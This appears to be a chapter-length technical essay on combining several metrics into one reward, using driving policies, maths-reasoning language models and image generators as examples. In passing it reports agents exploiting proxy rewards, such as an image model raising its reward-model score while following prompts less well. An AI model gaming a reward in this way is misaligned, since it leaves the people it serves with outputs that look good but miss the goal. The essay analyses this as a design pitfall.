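Even when some set of weights would select a good policy, a designer still has to find those weights. Bouyssou and colleagues argue that the obvious method, asking people how important each metric is, ignores the scales on which the metrics are measured. UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal to the buyer, but it should get a low weight if all the cars being considered are about equally safe. Under the guidance, the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 100 on each criterion, so a high weight would turn a trivial difference in safety into a large difference in total score.

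Parnell and Trainor (2009) point out in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* that importance weights have no mathematical definition. They found that students say they understand that a weight also depends on the range of scores, but then go back to judging importance alone.

### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, people judge a specific change in each metric, called its swing. Suppose designers are comparing driving policies on three metrics, with these invented figures:

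| Metric | Worst | Best | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 10,000 trips | 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Minutes per trip | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0.16 |
| Hard brakes per trip | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0.04 |

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), also from the UK government, describes a procedure like this:

1. Set the worst and best level of each metric.
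2. Imagine a car at the worst level on everything, and ask which single metric people would most like to move to its best level. Here they choose crashes, which get 100 points.
3. Ask how much the other swings matter compared with that one. Cutting the trip from 30 minutes to 20 gets 20 points, and eliminating hard braking gets 5.
4. Divide the points by their total, 125, so that the weights add up to 1.
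5. Score each policy from 0 to 1 on each metric, multiply by the weights and add the results.

A policy with 2 crashes per 10,000 trips, 28-minute trips and one hard brake per trip scores 0.77. A faster policy with 4 crashes, 20-minute trips and two hard brakes scores 0.71, so the safer policy ranks higher.

People can check the exchange rates these weights imply. One crash per 10,000 trips is worth 0.80 / 9, or about 0.089, and one minute per trip is worth 0.16 / 10, or 0.016. Avoiding one crash is therefore worth about 5.6 minutes on each of 10,000 trips, or about 926 hours in total. If that seems too low, people can revise their answers. A training reward with the same exchange rates would subtract 1 point per minute, 0.625 per hard brake and about 55,600 per crash.

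Suppose the designers discard the more dangerous policies, so that crashes range only from 2 to 1 per 10,000 trips. The crash swing is now a ninth of its former size, so it should get about 11 points. The weight on crashes falls from 0.80 to 0.31, even though the designers still treat a crash as equal to 926 hours. If they kept the weight at 0.80 and rescaled the scores to the new range, each crash would count nine times as much relative to time.

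An agent keeps finding new policies during training, so its designer needs fixed reference points for the worst and best levels. The guide calls this a global scale.

The example also assumes that every minute saved is worth the same. If that is wrong, people can pick the trip time whose value is halfway between those of the worst and best times, then do the same for each half to trace a curve. In the guide's call centre example, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

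### Converting outcomes to money

Prices are another source of exchange rates. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests a reward equal to the expected change in net profit for everyone with a stake in the trip. The reward would value outcomes without a price at what people are willing to pay for them. For deaths, governments already use the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation put at $11.6 million in 2020. It is a price for small changes in risk, so cutting one person's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000 is worth $116.

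Suppose one crash in 1,000 kills somebody. The brisk car crashes once in 100 trips, so its expected cost in deaths is $116 a trip, compared with $1.16 for the cautious car. The brisk car scored much higher in the unweighted sum, but once deaths are counted this way, people would have to value its other advantages at about $115 a trip for it to rank first.

This method assumes that every outcome has a defensible price. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties for breaking traffic laws include fines, time lost in court and perhaps prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. Adding up money also treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, and richer people can pay more to avoid the same risk.

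### Learning from experts' decisions

Designers can also infer weights from what experts do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They look for weights under which the expert's choices score at least as well as the alternatives. Suppose a driver stays behind a cyclist when waiting for a wide gap would take 5 seconds, but squeezes past when it would take 20. To that driver, a wide gap is worth a wait of between 5 and 20 seconds, and more examples would narrow the range.

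The inference assumes that the driver's choices were based on good priorities. If the driver squeezed past out of impatience, the weights will reflect that impatience. Knox and colleagues add that traditional versions learn only the weights on metrics the designer has listed, so they can't add a missing metric. A neural network could learn a more flexible reward, but there is no apparent way to evaluate the result without already knowing the right reward.

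*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a simpler version, in which psychologists fitted a weighted sum to an expert's judgements and then used the sum in place of the expert. In all five studies that Dawes tabulated, the sum predicted outcomes better than the experts did on average. Random weights with the right signs did about as well, which casts doubt on the usual explanation that the sum did better because it applied the expert's policy consistently. The experts had helped by choosing the variables and knowing which direction was good, but their weights added little.

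### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two outcomes is better than to give either a score. A common way to turn such comparisons into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the rewards for the two outcomes. A difference of 1 corresponds to 73% of people preferring A, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Suppose 73% of people prefer a trip that is one minute shorter, and 88% prefer one that gives cyclists 10 centimetres more room, with everything else equal. The extra room is then worth two minutes.

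This treats agreement between people as a measure of how strong their preference is. If everybody slightly prefers A, the estimated difference in reward is very large. Presumably nobody prefers a trip that ends in a crash, so any large enough crash penalty fits the data, whether it is 100 or 100,000. Designers could get a better estimate of the penalty by asking people to compare sets of trips, such as 10,000 trips with one crash against 10,000 faster trips with two.

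Fitted rewards also reproduce whatever the raters liked, as when Williams's principle against sycophancy got a negative weight. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on HPSv3, a reward model built from about a million human comparisons of both how good images looked and how well they matched the request. Training raised the HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered a checklist score for matching the request by about 14%. They conclude that even a reward model built from a great many comparisons can be a poor guide to whether an image follows its prompt.

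### Weights that change during training

Some methods adjust the trade-off as the agent learns. *GDPO* cites a 2025 method by Su and Cardie that changes the balance between accuracy and brevity according to how well a language model is doing. Knox and colleagues' rising collision penalty is more cautious, because it ends at a value the designer chose in advance.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares fixed and learned trade-offs in a mathematical model of an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. With fixed weights, the probability of each choice depends on the difference between the two options' weighted scores. If the probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula and following the rule is worth 5 points, the agent breaks the rule about 2% of the time when the task is worth 1 point, and more than 99% of the time when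 the task is worth 10. This happens even if people never approve of breaking the rule.

The learned version counts how often people reward each choice in each kind of situation, and the agent then makes choices in those proportions. If the count for each choice starts at one and people then reward following the rule 100 times in a row, the agent will still break the rule about 1% of the time.

Later training that rewards only the task can undo this. After 25 such rewards, the agent would break the rule about 20% of the time, and after 100, half the time. If people had rewarded the rule 1,000 times, it would take 1,000 task rewards to reach the same point. More experience therefore makes the learning harder to reverse, but violations begin long before the reversal is complete. An agent that forgets old experience is easier to change.

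Matching proportions is best in this model because the model assumes that many copies of the agent face the same uncertain conditions and that every copy that makes the wrong choice is eliminated. By contrast, if the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, a single agent would be right more often by always choosing the task (80%) than by matching the proportions (68%). Brennan and colleagues also caution that an agent learns good conduct only if its environment rewards good conduct, so it will learn to speed if people approve of speeding.

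### The case for equal weights

Since all these methods rest on doubtful assumptions, a designer might prefer to weight every metric equally. Dawes provides the best evidence for doing so. The table shows how strongly different predictions correlated with the outcome in four of the five studies. The last column gives the correlations for weights fitted to one set of cases and tested on others.

| What was predicted | Experts or other judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
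|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat fitted weights in three rows, although two of those rows concern the same students. Fitted weights are unreliable when there are few cases to learn from. Dawes recommends having at least 15 or 20 cases per variable before expecting fitted weights to do better than equal weights.

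Equal weights work because different weighted sums of the same variables often give similar rankings. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that changing the weights makes little difference near the best ones.

But the variables had all been chosen and coded so that a higher value predicted a better result. Dawes also standardised them first, and warned that equal weights would otherwise be "nonsensical". Sums with different weights generally seem to be similar as long as the variables aren't negatively correlated. For standardised variables X and Y, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is 0.8 if X and Y are uncorrelated, but 0 if their correlation is −0.8, so the choice of weights then matters a great deal. Safety and progress could easily be negatively correlated, especially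 among Pareto optimal policies.

The other difference is that nothing was optimising against Dawes's sums. They ranked students using test scores and grades the students already had. A trained agent searches for any behaviour that raises the sum, including behaviour unlike anything in the original data, so Goodhart's law applies.

In Dawes's best example of a policy decision, the Denver police wanted to replace their ammunition in 1974, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets. The three criteria were stopping a person from firing back, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The winning bullet was better at stopping people than the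 standard bullet and less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

Equal weights helped settle the dispute, but they weren't neutral. The ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so avoiding injury in effect counted about twice as much as stopping power. The decision was fairly safe, because eight bullets were Pareto optimal and any positive weights would have led to one of them.

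### NVIDIA's test of weights

*GDPO*, a January 2026 study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, tested how much weights matter when an optimiser is working on the score. The method it introduced modifies GRPO as follows:

1. Standardise each metric separately within the group of answers to a question.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
3. Standardise the totals again across the whole batch of questions, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of metrics.

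MO-GRPO also standardises each metric separately, but the third step is an addition. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.

GDPO distinguishes a pair of answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 from a pair with totals of 0 and 2, which GRPO does not. After GDPO's second step, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 for the first pair and −1.41 and 1.41 for the second.

GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction between answers. Suppose three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one metric and (0, 0, 1) on the other. With equal weights, the two sets of standardised scores cancel exactly, so GDPO gives all three answers zero advantage, as GRPO does. The paper's claim that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages is therefore wrong for equal weights.

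Standardising the metrics first also means that only the explicit weight counts. If a crash metric is either 0 or a fixed penalty, raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 has no effect because the standardised scores stay the same.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained language models on competition maths problems, with 16 answers per question. An answer got one point for being correct and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The models first learned to be brief, and their accuracy fell for a while as they did. To see whether weights could change this priority, the researchers lowered the weight on length and kept the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a conditioned reward, which gives the point for length only if the answer is correct.

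The table shows GDPO's results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on the AIME, a difficult maths competition. Answers longer than 4,000 tokens count as overlong.

| Length weight | Accuracy | Overlong | Accuracy, conditioned | Overlong, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | | |
| 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
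| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With the ordinary reward, reducing the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the model's behaviour, and overlong answers were rarer at 0.5 than at 0.75. They increased clearly only at 0.25, to just 3.9% of answers. GRPO showed the same pattern: overlong answers made up 2.1%, 2.5%, 2.3% and 4.9% of the total as the weight fell. Li and colleagues likewise found that smaller weights on an easy metric could delay a collapse without preventing it.

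A calculation suggests one reason. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers are correct, and only one answer, a correct one, is too long. After standardising, that answer gets 0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for length, because a violation that is rare within the group is far from the group's average. With a length weight of 0.5, its combined score is 0.97 − 1.88 = −0.91, so training makes this correct answer less likely. The combined score is positive only when the length weight is below about 0.26. This is a single invented group, but it fits the results. The same effect could help training discourage rare crashes, by giving them a large influence in the groups where they occur.

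Conditioning the length reward had a much larger effect. At a weight of 1, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Both final figures are better than before training, when 55.4% of answers were correct and 85.6% were overlong. Which reward is better depends on how much the designer values brevity. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the accuracy gain of 4.6 percentage points is about 1.4 problems. Across all five maths tests, average accuracy rose by less, from 68.8% to 70.4%, and overlong answers from 0.2% to 4.9%.

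The paper concludes that changing the weights has more predictable effects once the length reward is conditioned. This is clearest for GRPO, where the share of overlong answers on the AIME rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell. With GDPO, the share jumped to 31.9% at a weight of 0.75 and then hardly changed.

GDPO also did better than GRPO in most of the other experiments. On a tool-use task, a small model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. On programming tasks with three rewards, programs from the two methods passed similar shares of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its answers were too long.

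Ban and colleagues report that a plain weighted sum is very hard to tune when one metric varies much more than another. Training an image generator on attractiveness alone made its images match requests slightly less well, and training it on matching alone made them less attractive. Training on both with GDPO raised the matching score by 10.5% and the attractiveness score by 3.5%.

### Checking the weights

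One check is to extend the parked-car test to many pairs of outcomes, comparing the reward's rankings with people's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* gives the formula as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and people rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that tie only in people's judgement. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If a reward ranks eight pairs the same way people do, reverses one and ties on one, it scores 7 / √(10 × 9), or about 0.74.

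The formula weights all mistakes equally, so preferring a slightly bumpier ride affects the score as much as preferring a crash. A designer should therefore look at the reversed pairs as well as the score. The method can also compare distributions of outcomes, so it can include crash rates. The indifference-point test makes a similar comparison for a single risky choice.

Another check is to vary each weight and see whether the decision changes. In the swing-weighting example, the safer policy scores higher when saving 10 minutes gets 20 points, but the faster policy scores higher once that figure exceeds about 29. If people's answers range from 15 to 40, the choice of policy depends on whose answer is used. Parnell and Trainor recommend recording such disagreements and testing whether they change the decision, and report that the preferred option often stays the same.

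In an example from the UK guidance on options appraisal, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight on one criterion from 50% to 60% and reducing the weights on two others puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The example appears to contain an error, because C scores 80 on the first criterion in these calculations but 40 in an earlier table. With a score of 40, A would win under both sets of weights, so the scores are worth varying as well as the weights.

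Recalculating scores with new weights is quick, but it covers only existing policies. Training with those weights could produce a new policy or, as in NVIDIA's experiments, almost the same behaviour as before, and a designer needs to retrain the agent to find out which.

Designers should also report every metric separately, including its worst cases. When NVIDIA's researchers trained a smaller model with GRPO, its average length score stayed almost perfect, but after about 400 steps the longest answers in each batch grew sharply. The total reward is also worth reporting, because without it readers can't easily tell whether frequent collisions come from the reward or from poor optimisation. Of the eight papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely and found to reward a style of driving, only three reported the total.

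Finally, a designer should ask who could be harmed by each exchange rate. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, taxi companies, pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives. If only passengers take part in the swing weighting, the people who gain from faster trips decide how much risk cyclists should accept. Converting everything to money doesn't solve this problem, because total profit can rise while cyclists become worse off.

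The Government Analysis Function's guide separates the people who set the weights from the experts who estimate how each option performs, much as Hammond and Adelman did in Denver. For a car, engineers could estimate crash rates, and a group that includes cyclists and pedestrians could judge how much each swing matters. In the swing-weighting example, the faster policy saves passengers eight minutes a trip and causes two more crashes per 10,000 trips. The group would need to know how many of those extra crashes injure people outside the car.

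## Alternatives to a weighted sum

Some members of such a group might refuse to say how many minutes a crash is worth, and insist instead that the car crash no more than once in 1,000 trips, or that safety come before everything else. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a weighted sum misrepresents demands like these, because a high score on one metric can hide a critical violation on another. The paper recommends limits or priority orders for requirements that nobody should trade away. Designers can also keep a single score but change the formula, by looking only at the worst metric, multiplying the metrics, or penalising losses more than they reward gains.

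### Hard limits

A constrained decision process divides the metrics into a reward to maximise and one or more costs to keep within limits. With one cost, the task is to

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

where d is the limit. For the two driving policies, let the cost be the crash rate and let the reward be the sum of the other four scores, which is 3.25 for the cautious car and 3.82 for the brisk one. If the limit is one crash in 1,000 trips, the cautious car meets it and the brisk car doesn't, so the cautious car wins however far behind it is on everything else.

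The usual way to train an agent under a limit is to turn the limit back into a weight. This weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, changes during training. The agent maximises

reward − λ × (cost − d)

and after each update to the policy, the algorithm also updates the multiplier:

new λ = λ + step size × (cost − d)

The multiplier rises while the agent is over the limit, which strengthens the penalty, and falls once the agent is under it (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*). If an update would make the multiplier negative, the algorithm sets it to zero.

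Suppose λ starts at zero, the step size is 1,000, and training always produces whichever of the two driving policies scores higher. At first, that is the brisk policy. It exceeds the limit by 0.009, so each update raises λ by 9, and λ reaches 63 after seven updates. The cautious policy scores higher once λ passes 57.6, so training switches to it. The cautious policy is under the limit by 0.0009, so each update then lowers λ by 0.9 until the brisk policy scores higher again. Training then repeats a cycle of one update with the brisk policy and ten with the cautious one.

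The crash rate over this cycle averages exactly one in 1,000. But if training stops on the brisk policy, the finished car will crash ten times as often as the limit allows. Real policies change more gradually, but *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also describes oscillating multipliers as a source of instability. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that developers deploy the last version of a model, so good average behaviour during training isn't enough. It proposes a modified update for both the policy and the multiplier, and proves that the last version converges.

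The limit also applies only on average. A car that randomly chose the brisk policy on one trip in 11 would meet the limit exactly and earn a slightly higher reward than the cautious car (3.30 against 3.25). Other methods try to keep the agent safe in every situation, but it is difficult for them to work out which situations are safe, and they tend to be overcautious.

### What the limit costs

A limit on crashes indirectly sets how much reward a crash is worth. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) describes the final value of the multiplier as a "shadow price", meaning the reward the agent would gain for each extra unit of cost the limit allowed. In the driving example it is 57.6, so raising the limit from one crash in 1,000 trips to two would add about 0.058 to the average reward. A limit of one in 1,000 therefore gives crashes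 the same low weight as a fixed safety weight of 57.6. Designers can use this figure to check whether their limit reflects how bad they think a crash is.

Critics can fairly ask how the limit was chosen. One crash in 1,000 trips may sound strict, but it would allow a taxi making 20 trips a day to crash every 50 days on average. The best defense of using a limit is that a crash rate is easier to discuss than a weight. Girgis and colleagues state each limit as the share of attempts on which the agent may break a rule, and people can compare that share with the record of human drivers.

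The problem is more serious when the agent can't meet the limit. If the limit were one crash in 20,000 trips, both cars would exceed it, and λ would keep rising until the car did better by staying parked. Chittepu and colleagues' theory assumes that some policy can get below the limit, which designers would have to check first. Girgis and colleagues stop the multipliers from growing forever by making all the weights add up to one, but the weight on the reward can still shrink almost to zero, so the car could end up parked anyway.

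Parking might be the right response when a car can't meet a limit, but not if the car is already on a motorway. Bao and colleagues suggest that a system facing a conflict it can't resolve should ask for more information or refer the case to a person, which is practical only when there is time to wait for an answer.

### Multipliers inside GRPO

GRPO can distort the multiplier. Girgis and colleagues show that if the algorithm first combines the reward and costs and then divides by the group's standard deviation, the effective weight on each standardised cost is

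λ × (standard deviation of the cost) / (standard deviation of the combined score)

A cost that varies more within the group therefore has more influence, as it does with fixed weights. Multipliers add another problem because they keep changing. If a car has one limit on crashes and another on hard braking, raising the crash multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the combined score, which changes the effective weights on hard braking and the reward.

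To fix this, Girgis and colleagues standardise the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. They tested the method in a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. A fifth of the squares were lava, and the limit for each kind of violation was 1%. They also tested it on a driving benchmark and on maths problems. In all three settings, the method kept closer to the limits while performing the task as well as before or better.

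*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models in a learned simulation, also standardises reward and cost separately. It argues that an unsafe action with a high reward can still score highest under a fixed penalty, whereas a multiplier keeps rising until the average cost is within the limit.

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that, with separate standardisation, the agent no longer maximises exactly the original reward minus the original penalties, so the multiplier is no longer a shadow price in the original units. The method also doesn't help with groups of trips that contain no crash, where even a high multiplier has no effect. A limit protects only the metric it covers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the Lagrangian rule met the target for short answers but stopped solving the maths problems.

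### Limits on harmful answers

Much of the recent work on limits concerns language models. In Safe RLHF, people compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and a separate model learns to score each. Training then makes the language model as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit.

Chittepu and colleagues adapted this to a language model that has already finished training. The model writes several answers, and a program selects the one with the highest value of

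helpfulness − λ × harm

In their theory, raising λ never raises average harm, so they can use binary search to look for the smallest sufficient λ. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this gave a λ of 0.6. Answers were very harmful when λ was zero, and a λ of 2 made them less helpful and only marginally safer than at 0.6.

Those results came from specialised models that scored answers to 1,024 prompts. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, changing λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same quality. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the case for choosing λ carefully depend on trusting the specialised models. Full retraining with Safe RLHF gave a better balance of helpfulness and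 safety under both kinds of judge.

A limit on average harm can also allow rare but severe harm. Suppose one model gives an answer with a harm score of 1 once in 100 times, and another gives one with a score of 100 once in 10,000 times. Both average 0.01, so both meet the same limits. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the new model's full distribution of harm scores with a reference model's. Ideally, the new model should be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of harm.

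The constraint used in training is looser. Each model's harm scores are sorted from lowest to highest and compared rank by rank, and the improvements must add up to a target. Ranks where the new model is worse don't reduce the total. Suppose the reference model's harm score is 1 on 99% of answers and 10 on the rest, while the new model's is 0 on 99% and 1,000 on the rest. The improvements average 0.99 per answer, which could meet the target even though the worst answers score 100 times as high for harm. A second version of the method reduces this problem by giving more weight to the worst answers. In the experiments, the trained models were less harmful than Safe RLHF models and about as helpful, including on a set of harmful requests from a different source.

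### Priority orders

Someone who says safety comes first may mean a strict priority order, in which the other metrics only break ties. This rule ranks the cautious car first because 0.9999 is more than 0.99.

The rule would also rank a car that averages 0.9 crashes per 10,000 trips above one that averages 1, even if the safer car took twice as long on every trip. Few passengers would agree with that ranking. It would also be hard to establish which car was safer, because each would need to make about 7.6 million trips for the difference in crash rates to be twice its standard error. With fewer trips, the ranking would depend largely on luck.

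A threshold removes the reward for tiny gains. The rule now compares

the lower of (safety score, T)

and uses the other metrics to break ties. With T at 0.999, the cautious car still beats the brisk one. But a car that drives like the brisk one and crashes only once in 1,000 trips would tie with the cautious car on safety and beat it on the rest. The threshold needs a defensible number, just as a limit does. If no policy can reach it, the rule selects the safest one available, whereas a constrained decision process has no solution.

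*Safety embedding*, by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, compares limits on cost with priority orders. Limits are more flexible when some cost is acceptable, but the designer has to know the range of the cost in advance and use a more complex algorithm. Priority orders generally take less computation.

They then trained a car with its objectives in a strict order in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The first objective, safety, gave the car points for staying in the centre of the lane and keeping to the right. It deducted points for driving below 20 km/h, and 2,000 points for a collision or leaving the road. The second objective rewarded speed, progress and reaching the goal. The algorithm increased the weight on safety when the car's safety score was below its recent average, and reduced it otherwise. A tolerance that shrank to zero during training gave the car some freedom to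 explore at first.

By the end, the weight on safety had settled at about 5.7, with the weight on the second objective fixed at 1. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues then trained new cars with an ordinary weighted sum, using 5.7 and 1 as fixed weights:

| Training | Average speed | Trips without a crash | Trips that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | 20.8 km/h | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Fixed weights, same road | 7.5 km/h | 100% | 0% |
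| Fixed weights, harder road | 33.4 km/h | 98% | 98% |

On the original road, the car trained with fixed weights crawled until time ran out. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues note that a car moving at 10 km/h loses 0.35 points per step for being slow but can earn up to 0.625 for its position on the road. Crawling was still not the best policy under this reward. Judging by the reported averages, the crawling car earned roughly 0.1 safety points per step, compared with about 0.3 for the faster car trained with the priority order. The faster car also did better on the second objective, so its policy had a higher weighted sum, which training with fixed weights failed to find. The priority order may have helped mainly by changing the weight during training, which kept the optimiser from getting stuck.

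Putting safety first didn't make the car very safe. It crashed on 1.3% of trips, slightly more often than the brisk car. The study is preliminary, as it used three training runs per method and a simulator with no randomness. The safety objective also included a penalty for slow driving. Without that penalty, a parked car could have collected the points for lane position forever, and a strict order would have given it no incentive to move.

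### Worst scores and products

The worst-score rule is the Chebyshev rule with equal weights. The cautious car's largest shortfall is 0.30, in speed-keeping, and the brisk car's is 0.10, in smoothness, so the brisk car wins. The brisk car would get the same score even if it crashed on one trip in ten, because its largest shortfall would still be 0.10.

Multiplying the scores uses every metric and still favours balance, since a low score on any metric reduces the whole product. The product is about 0.43 for the cautious car and 0.82 for the brisk one, so the brisk car wins again. Both cars score close to 1 on safety, and multiplying by 0.99 instead of 0.9999 lowers the brisk car's product by only about 1%.

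Doubling any one score doubles the product, so improving the lowest score by a given amount helps most. For the same reason, changing a metric's units can't change the ranking, as long as zero stays in the same place. The position of zero matters a great deal, as it does in the NAVSIM score, where hitting a pedestrian counts as zero. If the driving designers set the zero for safety at one crash in 100 trips, the brisk car's product would be zero too.

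Maximizing the product of the scores, or the lowest score, can select a balanced policy from a dent in the Pareto front, which no weighted sum can do. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *C-MORAL* that this explains their results on drug design. They trained language models to improve some properties of a molecule while keeping others the same. A modified molecule counted as a success if every target property improved by a set margin and every other property stayed within a tolerance.

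With GRPO, they compared a plain average with the geometric mean, which is the product of N scores raised to the power 1/N. With GDPO, which standardises each property first, some scores are negative and the geometric mean doesn't work. They used a smooth version of the worst-score rule instead:

−log(e^−A₁ + e^−A₂ + …)

Here each A is the standardised score, or advantage, for one property. A molecule with advantages of 0.5 and 0.5 gets about −0.19, while one with 2 and −1 gets about −1.05, although a plain sum would rank them equally. The table shows the success rates for Mistral, a model with seven billion parameters:

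| How the scores were combined | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| Plain average | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Geometric mean or smooth worst score | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| The same, with rescaled properties | 48.9% | 47.0% |

Training on the plain average made the model worse than no training at all. The rescaling in the last row put every property on a curve from 0 to 1, which is steepest near the target and flattens beyond it. Gao and colleagues did not test a plain average of the rescaled scores, so their results don't show how much of the final improvement a weighted sum could have achieved with better metrics. However, GDPO removes differences in units before it combines the scores, so those differences can't explain its result, and the formula for combining them seems to have mattered.

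A molecule had to meet every requirement at once to count as a success, which also favoured the non-linear rules. A designer willing to trade one property for another might have judged the plain average less harshly. Gao and colleagues tested two models on one benchmark and estimated the properties with computer programs rather than laboratory tests.

Multiplying metrics still allows a gain in one to offset a loss in another. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a language model on its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score. They compared their own safety scorer with existing ones, including a general-purpose Llama model. In a setting for language learners, the model trained with the Llama scorer averaged 0.931 for safety and 3.04 for helpfulness. The model trained with their own scorer averaged 0.825 and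 4.71. The combined score rose from 2.83 to 3.88 because the gain in helpfulness outweighed the loss of safety.

Jiang and colleagues found the same result in all five settings they tested with this training method. The formula was the same for both scorers, so the difference came entirely from how they measured safety. Jiang and colleagues argue that poorly calibrated safety scores make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests, and that their scorer avoids this. Whether the less safe model is better depends on how harmful its unsafe answers are.

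### Concave utilities

A concave utility is a curve that flattens as the score rises, as a square root does. Designers can apply such a curve to every metric and then add the results. One example is SFELLA, short for "split-function exp-log loss aversion":

- for a gain x above zero, the utility is ln(1 + x)
- for zero or a loss, the utility is 1 − e^−x

A gain of 1 counts as 0.69 and a loss of 1 counts as −1.72, so it takes a gain of about 4.6 to offset a loss of 1. Larger losses quickly become almost impossible to offset. A loss of 3 would require a gain of about 194 million.

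For small losses, the curve is almost a straight line, and all the shortfalls in the driving example are small. If the designers treat each shortfall as a loss, the total utility is −0.84 for the cautious car and −0.20 for the brisk one. The brisk car's safety shortfall of 0.01 lowers its utility by 0.01005, barely more than in a plain sum.

So the brisk car wins under every rule that combines the five scores as they stand. The last column below shows how many times larger the safety shortfall would have to be, for both cars, before the cautious car won:

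| Rule | Cautious | Brisk | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of shortfalls (lower is better) | 0.75 | 0.19 | 57.6 |
| Largest shortfall (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 30 |
| Product of scores (higher is better) | 0.43 | 0.82 | 48.6 |
| SFELLA (higher is better) | −0.84 | −0.20 | 50.5 |

Changing the formula doesn't fix a badly scaled metric. The worst-score rule roughly halves the correction needed, and the other two formulas reduce it by less than a fifth. Limits and priority orders avoid the problem because they compare crash rates only with a limit or with other crash rates, so the scale of progress or comfort doesn't matter.

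SFELLA is even more sensitive to scale than a weighted sum, because changing the units of a metric moves it to a different part of the curve. It is meant for scores mostly between −3 and 3. If the driving designers reported collisions per 10,000 trips, the brisk car would have a safety loss of 100, and nothing could make up for it.

A concave utility's main advantage over a threshold is that it has no sudden cut-off. In one simulated task, an agent had to carry bottles along a corridor. It could carry two at once, but then it risked dropping and breaking one. During training, an agent with a threshold on safety sometimes picked up two bottles and then stopped making progress, because any way of finishing was too risky. An agent using SFELLA kept learning, because deliveries always earned it some reward. Both agents ended up equally good at the task, but the SFELLA agent made fewer mistakes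 during training. SFELLA did worse than the threshold rule on a different task, pushing a box without trapping it against a wall.

A related function, which squared the safety score and counted the result as a loss, did worse than a plain sum. It was designed for safety scores that are never positive, but in these tasks an agent could earn a positive score by undoing damage, and squaring turned that reward into a penalty.

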